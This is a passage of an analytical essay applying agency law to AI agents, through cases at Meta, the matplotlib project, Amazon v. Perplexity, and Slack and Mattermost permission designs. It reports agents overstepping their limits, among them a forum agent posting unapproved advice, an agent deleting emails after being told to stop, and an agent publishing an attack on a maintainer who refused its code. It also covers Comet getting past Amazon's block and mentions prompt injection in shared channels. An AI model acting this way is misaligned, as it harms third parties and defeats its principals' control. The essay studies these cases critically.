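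Meta ran a forum where employees went for technical help, and it allowed an AI agent to post there. In *CSX v. Recovery Express* (2006), a federal court in Massachusetts considered a comparable question about company email addresses. A man had used an address at Recovery Express's domain to arrange a purchase of out-of-service railcars from the rail company CSX, which argued that the address made him look like Recovery Express's agent. The court held that the address alone was not enough (Gelman, 2006, *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent*). Otherwise, the judge wrote, even a night watchman with a company address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president could (quoted in The Daily Record, 2006).

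An email address can still count as evidence of authority, alongside other evidence. HuffPost's *An Email Account Creates the Appearance of Employment* describes a Texas appeal, *PanAmerican Operating v. Maud Smith Estate*, about a contractor who negotiated an oil and gas lease by email. The company had let the contractor use its email, street address and phone line, and the court considered the email account as one factor in whether the contractor had apparent authority.

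By analogy, the agent's access to the forum showed that Meta let it post there, but not that anyone at Meta had approved this answer. The asker had even less reason to think that the people responsible for the affected data had agreed to the change. A human colleague's reply would not have carried that approval either, since employees often give each other informal advice on such forums. The asker's case would be stronger if Meta had told employees to bring technical questions to the agent, or if the team in charge of the data had regularly used it to issue instructions.

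The asker may instead have followed the advice only because it looked correct, without wondering who had approved it. In that case the harm came from trust in the content, not from apparent authority. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output.

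### What the bot label told readers

Clayton said the employee who dealt with the agent was "fully aware" that it was a bot, and cited a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reported that the post was labeled as AI-generated.

Language models often give wrong answers in a confident tone, so the label was a good reason to test the advice before using it, and Clayton's criticism of the asker is partly fair. But the label showed only that an AI had written the text. It would have been equally accurate if the engineer had tested the answer before posting it, had posted it without reading it, or had never seen it. A reader who trusts the engineer's judgement would want to know which of these had happened.

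At a company where employees use agents to talk to colleagues, a bot label might even make a reply look approved, because readers may assume a colleague sent the agent to help them. It would also often be wrong to assume that no human has seen a post with that label.

Some recipients of the Muse messages that Reuters described had a similar problem. Meta employees received messages from the agent about a childcare request they had not made and product orders they had not placed. One man, who had never discussed banking with Muse, got two bank balances in the middle of his usual updates on fishing weather and feared that they belonged to someone else. He knew that a bot had sent the message, but not whose information it contained or why it had come to him.

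A more useful footer on the Meta forum would have shown who made the request and whether anyone had checked the answer. It could have read, "Posted automatically after a request by [the engineer]. Nobody has reviewed this answer." The forum software could fill in both from its own records, so readers would not have to rely on the language model's account of its permission. The person who asked the question could then have contacted the engineer before changing anything.

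### What a private draft would have changed

If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer could have tested, corrected, posted or discarded it. The agent would not have needed to guess whether "analyse" included "answer", because the engineer would have decided separately whether to post. A forum question can usually wait a few minutes for that decision.

The restriction would have to be part of the software, because an agent may not follow an instruction to wait even when the limits of its authority are clear. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive. Privacy Guides reports that she explicitly told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

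A programmer commenting on Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) described a smaller mistake of the same kind. The programmer had asked a chatbot to propose a code change in a personal copy of a public software project, and the chatbot submitted the change to the public project. The programmer then stopped giving such tools permission to upload code. An agent on Meta's forum could likewise be allowed to draft replies but not to post them until the engineer pressed a button. Some workplace products already hold an agent's results for review.

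A draft would not necessarily have prevented the security incident. The engineer may have consulted the agent because they didn't know the answer, and so might have missed the error. They might also have approved the text without reading it carefully. The Verge suggests that a human might have done more testing before sharing such advice, which is plausible but far from certain. The other security issues would have remained either way.

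Approval could even have made a wrong answer more persuasive, because the asker would have seen that a colleague chose to post it. An engineer who could not judge the draft would therefore have needed to say so in the post or leave the question for someone who knew the system.

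## The matplotlib project: an agent publishing for an unnamed operator

At Meta, the people dealing with bad advice from the agent could at least find the engineer who had called it. A month earlier, another AI agent had published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and for about six days nobody came forward as the agent's operator.

### The refusal, the article and the operator's statement

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers called maintainers decide what goes into it. They work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by a maintainer named Shambaugh, describes a surge of poor pull requests made with AI. The project responded by requiring all new code to have a human who can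 show that they understand it.

The visitor was an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun. Its own account, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is dated 11 February and covers the previous two hours. The agent proposed replacing a slow operation in three places and measured a 36% gain in speed, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request, writing that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The agent then searched his GitHub history and found that matplotlib had accepted similar work from him, including a change with a 25% gain. It wrote an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, published it on its own website and posted a link in the closed pull request. Most human contributors would have appealed to the other maintainers first, but the agent only listed this among its next steps.

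In a second post, Shambaugh explains the refusal more fully. He had found the possible improvement himself, and describing it took longer than making the change would have. The project reserves easy tasks like this to train newcomers, and that effort is wasted on an agent that will not stay. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

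The programmer Willison (2026) linked to Shambaugh's first post on 12 February. With a reader's help, Shambaugh compiled a record of the agent's activity, which runs without a break for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. The article appeared eight hours into that period.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article, and Shambaugh published long extracts from their statement. The operator had run the agent on a virtual machine separate from their own data, with its own accounts and language models from several companies. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to issues, and blog frequently about its work so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

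The operator wrote that they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the article before it appeared. One line in the extract reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it is almost certainly missing a "not", because it comes between two denials. When the agent later reported criticism of its conduct, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

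Nobody can verify the operator's version of events. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software ran the account, but weaker evidence that nobody steered it, since the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours. If the operator ordered the article, the agent had actual authority and later acceptance is irrelevant. The harder legal questions arise if the operator's version is true.

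### Whether the instructions covered the article

The operator's main defence is that they never asked for an attack. But the agent's actual authority depends on what it could reasonably understand from everything the operator had told it. The operator had told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, to answer people itself, and not to ask the operator. A post reporting that matplotlib had turned down a change, and arguing that maintainers should judge code on its merits, would have been well within those instructions. They much less clearly permitted 1,100 words about a named volunteer's motives.

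The agent also had a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. The file included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", but it also had a section headed "The Only Real Rule", which instructed the agent not to be an asshole. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats Shambaugh's observation that the file contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

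The agent's authority depends partly on who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw agents may edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the operator wrote the line, it was a vague manifestation by the principal. If the agent added it, it gave the agent no permission, because authority has to come from the principal. The file required the agent to tell its user about changes. An operator who was told and left the line in place would have accepted it to some extent, but there is no record that this happened.

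The agent therefore probably lacked the authority to publish the article. This does not absolve the operator, who had told an agent with its own website not to ask questions.

### When the principal is hidden

In agency law, a principal is undisclosed if the outsider does not know that the agent is acting for anyone, and unidentified if the outsider knows that the agent is acting for someone but not who it is. In both cases, a contract that the agent had authority to make normally binds both the principal and the agent, so the outsider has at least one person to hold to it.

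People who knew how OpenClaw works would have known that MJ Rathbun had an operator, but not who it was. Shambaugh, for example, appealed in his first post to "the person who deployed this agent". Other readers could have thought the agent had no principal, since its profile described a mission to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", as if it worked for itself.

Apparent authority depends on something the principal said or did that the outsider could see, so it is hard to apply when the principal is undisclosed. Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement partly fills this gap with two rules. Under one, an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected if the principal had been known. The classic example is *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case of the 1890s. A brewery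 owned a beerhouse, but the manager's name stayed over the door. The brewery had forbidden him to buy cigars on credit. He bought them anyway, and the brewery had to pay the seller, who had never heard of it.

The other rule resembles the one that put Ben at risk when he let the saleswoman quote a wrong date. An undisclosed principal who knows that others may rely on the agent's unauthorised conduct and be harmed by doing so must take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. Suppose MJ Rathbun had promised to maintain a piece of matplotlib for a year, and the maintainers had thrown away their own version. An operator who watched this happen and said nothing could not later disown the promise.

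Neither rule helps Shambaugh much, because he had not relied on anything the agent promised. His more basic difficulty was that software cannot be sued, unlike a human agent who hides a principal's name. Shambaugh writes that the person who deployed the agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on.

### What a host can assume about such a visitor

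Maintainers used to be able to infer from a pull request that somebody had read the code, worked out a fix and cared enough to send it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), published the day after the agent's article, describes the friction of contributing as a natural, if imperfect, filter that protected trust between strangers. An agent that looks for bugs on a timer removes most of that friction, and with it the reason to assume that a person stands behind each proposal.

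When a visitor is plainly an AI agent and names no one, the host can reasonably assume that somebody started it, but not that this person has read the proposal, will answer questions about it or even knows that the project exists. That caution would have been right for MJ Rathbun. Longterm Wiki counts 26 copies of other people's projects in the agent's account, many of them in computational chemistry. Matplotlib was one host among many, and the operator could hardly have had a considered view about each.

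The maintainers were justified in refusing the code without testing it, because matplotlib's policy calls for a human who understands the change, and an unnamed operator who tells the agent to handle all replies has not supplied one. The operator argued in a statement that, at worst, maintainers could close the request and block the account. But somebody has to read a request before closing it, and the operator imposed that work on volunteers who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

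GitHub lets anyone open a pull request, but that doesn't show that matplotlib wanted this one, just as an unlocked roadmap doesn't show that Ben's team wants strangers to set its dates. The first attempt was perhaps excusable if the agent had missed the policy. After Shambaugh's reply, the host's wishes were clear, and the agent had no good reason to think that a link to an attack on him was welcome in the same thread. The article itself was on the agent's own site, so permission to publish it had to come from the operator rather than matplotlib.

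A host also can't count on a refusal reaching a person. Shambaugh says he wrote his reply mostly for future agents that might read the page. That was sensible, but an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may never report it to anyone who could stop the agent.

### The conditions of ratification

If the article was unauthorised, the operator could still have made it their own by ratifying it afterwards. The Restatement sets several conditions.

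Under § 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent on the person's behalf". The word "acted" covers hidden principals, because an agent can act for someone without saying so. But a person cannot ratify a stranger's act, even if they are pleased with the result.

The Ninth Circuit applied this condition in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), which the American Law Institute summarises. AC Referral, a company that found customers for other businesses, bought lists of phone numbers and sent an advertisement by text message. American law forbids automated texts of this kind without the recipient's consent. The plaintiff claimed that three lenders and two marketing companies had ratified the text, and sued them rather than AC Referral. AC Referral was not an agent of four of these defendants and had never claimed to be, so those four had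 nothing to ratify.

The fifth company did have an agency relationship with AC Referral, but it escaped liability because it did not know about the unlawful texts. Under § 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts and was unaware of that gap. The court also found that the company had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. This finding matters because a principal could otherwise avoid responsibility by not investigating.

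Section 4.07 requires the principal to accept all of a single act or transaction. A merchant whose broker buys wheat on credit without permission can't keep the wheat and reject the credit terms. Under § 4.05, acceptance has no effect if it comes after events have made it unfair to the outsider, for example because the outsider has withdrawn from the deal.

Under § 4.01, the principal can accept through conduct, without saying "I accept", if the conduct justifies a reasonable assumption that the principal consents. Keeping the wheat and selling it would normally be enough, provided that the merchant knew how the broker had bought it.

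### Whether the operator accepted the article

The first condition is probably met, if we treat the software as an agent for this comparison. MJ Rathbun claimed in the article to speak only for itself, but the operator had set the agent up, chosen its work and told it to blog. The operator was much closer to the fifth company in *Kristensen* than to the other four.

By their own account, the operator knew nothing about the article when it appeared, so their silence in the first hours was not acceptance. The agent then told them about negative feedback on the pull request where it had posted a link to the article. That report gave the operator good reason to open the link, so from then on they could not easily plead ignorance.

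The strongest evidence that the operator accepted the article is that it stayed online. The operator's later statement showed that they could publish on the site, and the agent kept running for six days. The article was doing harm in that time, as about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. But an operator may leave a page up through neglect or fascination as easily as through approval. Shambaugh takes the fact that the article stayed up after the agent apologised as a sign that no operator was present. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. After that request, even an operator who hated the article had a reason to leave it up.

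The explanation is weaker evidence of adoption, because explaining how an act came about is not the same as adopting it, and the operator wrote that they did not know why the agent had chosen to publish a "takedown". But the operator also wrote that they had thought of the project as a social experiment and that "it absolutely turned into one". If they wanted the attention, they arguably kept that benefit, as the merchant kept the wheat. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can hand back attention.

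The apology, however, is weak evidence that the operator rejected the article. People who apologise for an act are normally rejecting it, but the wording, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", leaves open whether there was any harm. The operator never defended what the article said about Shambaugh, and also ended the project. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent's profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator deleted its virtual machine. Deleting the machine may have destroyed the best evidence of who wrote which instructions.

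"You should act more professional" is the hardest of the operator's responses to classify. The operator criticised the agent's manner but left the article up. A manager who said this to an employee after reading such an article would seem to have accepted the employee's right to publish it, if not the tone. Under Section 4.07, the operator could not stand by the argument about judging code on its merits while disowning the insults around it, because both were part of one publication, but they could stand by the code change and reject the article, because those were separate acts.

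The operator probably did not ratify the article, since they rejected it, though late and half-heartedly. They may still be responsible for it, because the law can also hold a principal liable for careless supervision, even if the principal never approved the result.

### What an agent can learn from silence

An agent like MJ Rathbun rarely hears from its operator, so it matters how the agent interprets the silence. As with Ben and the roadmap, what the silence means depends heavily on whether the principal was looking.

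Suppose an agent initially thinks its operator is equally likely to approve or disapprove of a post. The operator never comments on posts they like and always objects to any they read and dislike. If they read nine posts in ten, silence raises the probability of approval from 50% to about 91%. If they read one in ten, it rises only to about 53%. The operator of MJ Rathbun asked "any blog updates?", which suggests they had not been reading the blog. They had also told the agent not to bring them questions, which removed one way they might have learned that something was wrong.

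Even when a principal is paying attention, an agent can take their silence as approval only for acts like those they have seen. If the operator had read twenty posts about bug fixes and objected to none, the agent would have had good reason to write another. But it would not have learned whether it could publish an attack on a person, because none of those posts attacked anyone. Shambaugh, the person attacked, had also objected in public, and an operator's failure to answer does not cancel that objection.

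Corrections can mislead an agent too. In a later comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent said its operator had told it to work out issues with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that users of a language model pay for). The comment was confused, with the agent claiming at one point that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives it little weight. But if the instruction was real, an agent could easily conclude that attacking a maintainer is too expensive, rather than wrong.

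After an act that nobody approved, the agent would therefore do better to report it specifically enough that the operator's answer is informative. "There was some negative feedback on the matplotlib request" is likely to get a five-word reply. "I published an article that accuses a named maintainer of prejudice, he has objected, and it is still online. Should I take it down?" gives the operator the facts that § 4.06 requires and asks for a decision. If no answer comes, the agent still has no permission for the article. It can take the page offline while it waits and keep a copy, because the operator can restore the article later but can't undo its effect on people who have read it.

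## Amazon v. Perplexity: a user's permission and a site owner's refusal

Matplotlib's maintainers could turn MJ Rathbun away because they could see that it was an AI agent. Amazon had more trouble turning away the AI agent built into Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. The agent shops inside customers' own Amazon accounts, so it looks to Amazon like the customer. The customers had asked for its help, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Amazon sued in November 2025, and the courts had to consider whose permission mattered.

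### How Comet shops and why Amazon objected

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome and Safari do. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writes that when a user tells the agent, called the Assistant, to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. The technical blog Educated Guesswork points out that an agent of this kind uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person. A site therefore doesn't have to do anything to support it, and has no easy way to opt out.

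Amazon's lawyer gave the company's account of the history in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025. According to the letter, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. Comet then used the customers' own accounts instead. Amazon blocked it in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block.

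The technical dispute was about the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. It is far cruder than the signed credentials that South and colleagues propose, but it would have been enough for Amazon to recognise the Assistant. Amazon says Comet posed as Google Chrome, while Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after the block. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) summarises Amazon's terms as requiring AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. If Comet had complied, Amazon could have blocked it at once, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to comply.

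### The two arguments

Perplexity argues that the agent is only the customer acting through software. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity's opening brief on appeal compared the agent's shopping to a person visiting the store with a web browser. When Safari fills in a customer's address and card number at checkout, nobody thinks that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity also argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what its user tells it to do.

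Perplexity claimed that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). This is plausible, since Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, but a site owner can have selfish reasons for refusing a visitor and still be entitled to refuse.

Amazon argues that a customer cannot let an agent into a computer system whose owner has refused it entry. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". In a public statement, it compared Comet to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In court, Amazon added that the Assistant does much more than display pages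 and that Perplexity's servers direct its actions. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

Neither comparison fits very well. Unlike Comet, Safari does not choose which kettle to buy. A delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public, whereas Comet runs an errand for one customer who already has an account. It is more like a friend she sends to collect a takeaway. The restaurant could still turn the friend away, although few restaurants would want to.

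### The trial court's order and the 2016 precedent

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant during the lawsuit. To get one, Amazon had to show, among other things, that it would probably win. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. Under the part of the federal Act that Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

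Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 in response, partly on the time employees spent developing tools to block Comet.

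Her main precedent was the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Vachani ran Power Ventures, whose website showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Midpage's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures* sets out the facts. In December 2008, Power ran a promotion that users could share with their Facebook friends by clicking a button marked "Yes, I do!". This caused Facebook's system to send messages, including more than 60,000 emails that named Facebook as the sender. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Power got around the blocks and kept copying data.

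The court held Power liable only for what it did after the letter. Before then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was permission to use Facebook's computers. Once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission, the users' consent "was not sufficient to grant continuing authorization", according to the ruling as quoted in Mondaq's *The Law and Business of Social Media* (2016).

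*Power Ventures* closely parallels the Comet dispute. In both cases, customers had asked for the service, the owner objected in writing and put up a block, and the company allegedly bypassed it. Jones Day notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before. But *Power Ventures* was almost entirely about authorization. The judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers because the point did not affect the case, whereas Perplexity denied having accessed Amazon's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls Chesney's short order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents.

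### What the appeals court decided

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. At the June hearing, the judges sounded doubtful about Perplexity's comparison with ordinary browsers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). But on 4 August they ruled for Perplexity and set the injunction aside.

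Judge Smith wrote that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool and asked who had used it to access Amazon's system. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, and the court held that this alone does not count as entering Amazon's system. The customer had entered it, with the Assistant's help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as technically correct because "users operate the tool, not Perplexity".

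The court was also cautious because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might have been guilty of helping it break in.

*Power Ventures* is still good law, but under this ruling much depends on who enters the system. If a company's own computers enter a site after the owner has refused, users' consent presumably still doesn't protect the company. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in with a customer's password looks much more like Power than Comet did. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering. It would be a little strange if the outcome depended on which computer sends the request, since the customer's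 wishes and Amazon's objection would be the same either way.

The judges called the facts of the case narrow and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with its own users. Amazon can therefore presumably ban agents in those terms and enforce the ban against customers who break it, though few shops would want to act against their own customers.

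On 18 August, according to the legal writer Yona, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents entering "their secure systems". The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). As of December 2026, Comet may therefore still shop on Amazon. The lawsuit is back in the trial court, which has apparently not decided it yet.

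### Authority from the customer, permission from the shop

Chesney's order distinguishes between authority to act for someone, which comes from the principal, and permission to be in a place, which comes from whoever controls it. A customer who tells Comet to buy a kettle has authorised the purchase even if Amazon objects to Comet, so she owes the price and the kettle is hers. If Comet bought a second kettle that she had not asked for, Amazon's permission for Comet to be on its site would not authorise that purchase.

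The two earlier incidents each lacked a different kind of consent. Meta let the agent post on its forum, but the engineer had not asked it to. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to offer code to matplotlib, but the project did not want it to.

The Ninth Circuit did not reject this distinction. It held that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers, so Amazon's refusal made no difference under this statute. The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that a user's request overrides a host's objection.

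### A member's agent in Ben's channel

Suppose the IT department has not added the company's AI agent to Ben's channel. Ana opens the channel in a browser like Comet and tells its agent to sort out the launch date. She is a member, so she may read and write in the thread, but Ben's team has never agreed to an agent.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ana is the one who enters the channel, and she is allowed to, so nobody has broken in. But she was given membership as a colleague, and that doesn't obviously include the right to bring an agent. What the agent may do depends partly on what Ben has said about it.

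If Ben has said nothing, the agent is in roughly the position Power was in before Facebook's letter, and could reasonably treat a member's request as enough for modest uses, such as looking up the date and telling Ana privately. Posting is more doubtful, because a message sent from Ana's account looks like her own, and Ben can't object to an agent he doesn't know is there. The agent should at least leave the sending to Ana, or label the message as its own.

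If Ben has pinned a note that reads "No AI agents in here, please", Ana's request is no longer enough for the agent to take part, though she is still welcome herself. The agent should tell her about the note and leave the thread to her, since carrying on under her name would be what Amazon complained of.

Suppose instead that Ben is happy to have agents in the channel. Ana's agent may then work there openly, but it doesn't gain his team's authority to change the roadmap.

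It is also less clear who can refuse. Amazon owns its store and writes the rules for it. Ben runs the channel, but the company owns it, and the IT department decides where the company's own agent may work. Ben can't let in an outside agent if IT has banned them, and his note may have no official force if company policy allows agents in every channel. The agent can still learn from the note what his team wants, and saving Ana a few minutes of reading is a poor reason to ignore it.

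### How a shop differs from a workspace

A customer's Amazon account mostly holds information about her, such as her orders, addresses and payment details, so whether to show it to Perplexity is largely her decision. Ben's channel is full of other people's messages, perhaps including plans the team has not announced. An agent that worked as Comet does would send screenshots of them to an outside company, and Ana can't consent to that for her colleagues. Ben's silence is therefore weaker evidence of permission, even just to read, than a shop's silence would be, unless their company has already approved the agent for this kind of material.

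A shop also invites the public in to buy things, and an agent that completes a purchase does something the shop generally wants. Much of Amazon's letter is about how well Comet shops. Kaba complains that it may not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The appeals court found this sort of harm rather abstract, since customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Ben's team, by contrast, has no customers in its channel. People there may speak freely because they know who is reading, and an agent can make them less open even if it makes no mistakes.

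Competition matters too. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". When a very large retailer keeps out other companies' shopping agents, there is some reason to suspect it is protecting its own sales, and shoppers may lose a useful service. Ben earns nothing by keeping agents out of his channel, so his refusal deserves less suspicion.

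Another reason not to apply the court's answer to the workplace is that the court read the Act narrowly to avoid exposing ordinary shoppers to prosecution. A rule that an agent should stay out of a channel when the team objects carries no such risk, so it can reasonably be stricter than the Act.

Finding out what the host wants is also easier at work. Amazon has published terms that an agent can read, but it is unlikely to answer a question about one customer's kettle. Ben's channel may have no written rule about agents, but Ana can ask him before her agent reads anything.

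## Slack and Mattermost: agents that use the summoner's permissions

Comet shopped through the account of the customer who gave it an errand. Slack and Mattermost, two workplace chat services, support AI agents that work in a similar way inside shared channels. This design, called delegated permissions, lets an agent use the summoner's accounts and access rights. A company has usually already decided what each employee may open and change, so it has few new decisions to make about what an agent using Ana's rights may do for her. The difficulty is that other people in the channel also read the answer to Ana's request.

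### From the mention to the record

Suppose Ben's channel is on Mattermost and Ana tags the agent there. Under the rules in Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, her request would go roughly like this:

1. Mattermost stores Ana's user ID as that of the "initiator", its word for the summoner.
2. The agent reads the thread and proposes a tool call, a request to another program, such as one to change the date on the roadmap.
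3. A card appears in the thread with Accept and Reject buttons that work only for Ana. She sees the details of the proposed change, while everyone else sees only the tool's name.
4. If she accepts, Mattermost runs the tool as Ana. Where an outside service gives each employee a separate login, Mattermost uses the access token it holds for her, and the service applies the limits on her account.
5. The agent posts its answer from its own account, but the record names Ana as the person who started and approved the call.

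Two people who ask an agent the same question may get different answers, because one has access to more content than the other. Mattermost still treats tool use in channels as experimental and keeps it off until an administrator enables it.

Slack leaves more to developers, because other companies build many of the agents that run on it. When Ana tags an agent, the agent's software receives a notice with a token attached. According to Slack's *Context management*, an agent using its own account needs this token to search the workspace. To search Ana's private channels and direct messages, the agent also needs her consent, which she can withdraw. Slack (2026) replaced a single search permission with separate ones for public channels, private channels and direct messages, so she can allow one without the others.

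Slack's *Agent design* sets a general rule that an agent should not read or use anything the person who invoked it could not open themselves, including files and call transcripts. Slack's *Governance and trust* adds that developers should log who triggered each request, which channels the agent opened and what it did.

Ana's access rights set only an upper limit on what the agent can open. Her account may have access to thousands of files unrelated to the launch date, whereas the rule that Wu takes from Kerr would limit the agent to the errand. Separate search permissions and Mattermost's option to give an agent only selected tools help a little, but neither restricts the agent to the files needed for the errand.

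### Why only the summoner can approve

Mattermost's server enforces the rule about the buttons. Before any tool runs, the server compares the ID of whoever clicks Accept with the stored ID and refuses the request if they differ. Just hiding the buttons from other people would be weaker, because someone with a little technical skill could send the same request without a button.

Mattermost has this rule mainly because the tool acts under Ana's identity, so only she has the standing to consent to the consequences. If any of three colleagues could approve, it would also be harder to work out afterwards whose login the tool had used. Mattermost calls approval by an onlooker a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses one person's permissions at someone else's request. Even administrators can't approve a call for Ana, but they decide in advance whether each tool requires approval every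 time, only outside private conversations, or never.

In agency terms, this makes the summoner the agent's sole principal, within limits that the IT department sets as deployer. Everyone else in the thread is a third party, even Ben's team, which runs the channel. The card removes much of the earlier trouble with Ana's vague request. The agent no longer has to guess whether "sort out" includes an edit, because Ana sees the proposed edit and expressly authorises it by clicking Accept.

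However, she can't agree on the team's behalf by clicking the button. Mattermost changed the button's label from "Approve" to "Accept" partly to show that the user is "not granting approval on behalf of the channel".

Her approval is also a useful check only if she reads what she is approving. Slack warns that frequent confirmations train people to click without reading, and Mattermost may offer an "Accept all" button when several calls are waiting.

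The other people in the thread can still influence the work. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling for Secure Operations* gives the example of a section chief who watches an analyst's research and suggests widening the date range. The chief can't approve anything, but the analyst can take the advice and summon the agent again. Ben can likewise influence Ana's agent by persuading Ana.

In this design, Ben's messages in the thread are information for the agent, not instructions. A language model can mistake one for the other, and a participant could exploit this through prompt injection, which is text written to pass as an instruction to the agent. The agent would then act with Ana's access rights, and the approval card might be her last chance to notice the injection.

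### An authorised reading and an unauthorised disclosure

Access rights determine what the agent may read for someone, but not who may read its answer. Suppose the summoner this time is Ben, who isn't a visitor. He is the only person in the channel allowed to open the file with the salaries of his team's two designers. He tags the agent in a thread and asks whether the budget has room for a third.

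The agent uses Ben's access rights to open the salary file, because it needs the figures to answer him. It then replies in the thread: "Yes. The current designers earn £48,000 and £61,000, which leaves £55,000 for a third." Everyone in the channel can now see both salaries. No permission check failed, because the system checked only whether Ben may read the file, and he may.

Ben probably expected an answer in the thread, but a reasonable assistant who knew the file was restricted would not have taken his yes-or-no question as a request to publish salaries. Even an explicit instruction from Ben might not have been enough, because the company let him read the file so he could manage his team, and that doesn't obviously allow him to show it to others. Permission to share it would have to come from whoever controls the salary data, perhaps the personnel department, and the file's access list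 shows only who may open it.

Leaving out the individual figures would not necessarily help. If the agent said "The two designers cost £109,000 together", each designer could subtract their own salary to find the other's. "Yes, there is room for a third" answers Ben's question and discloses much less.

### Answers that everyone can see

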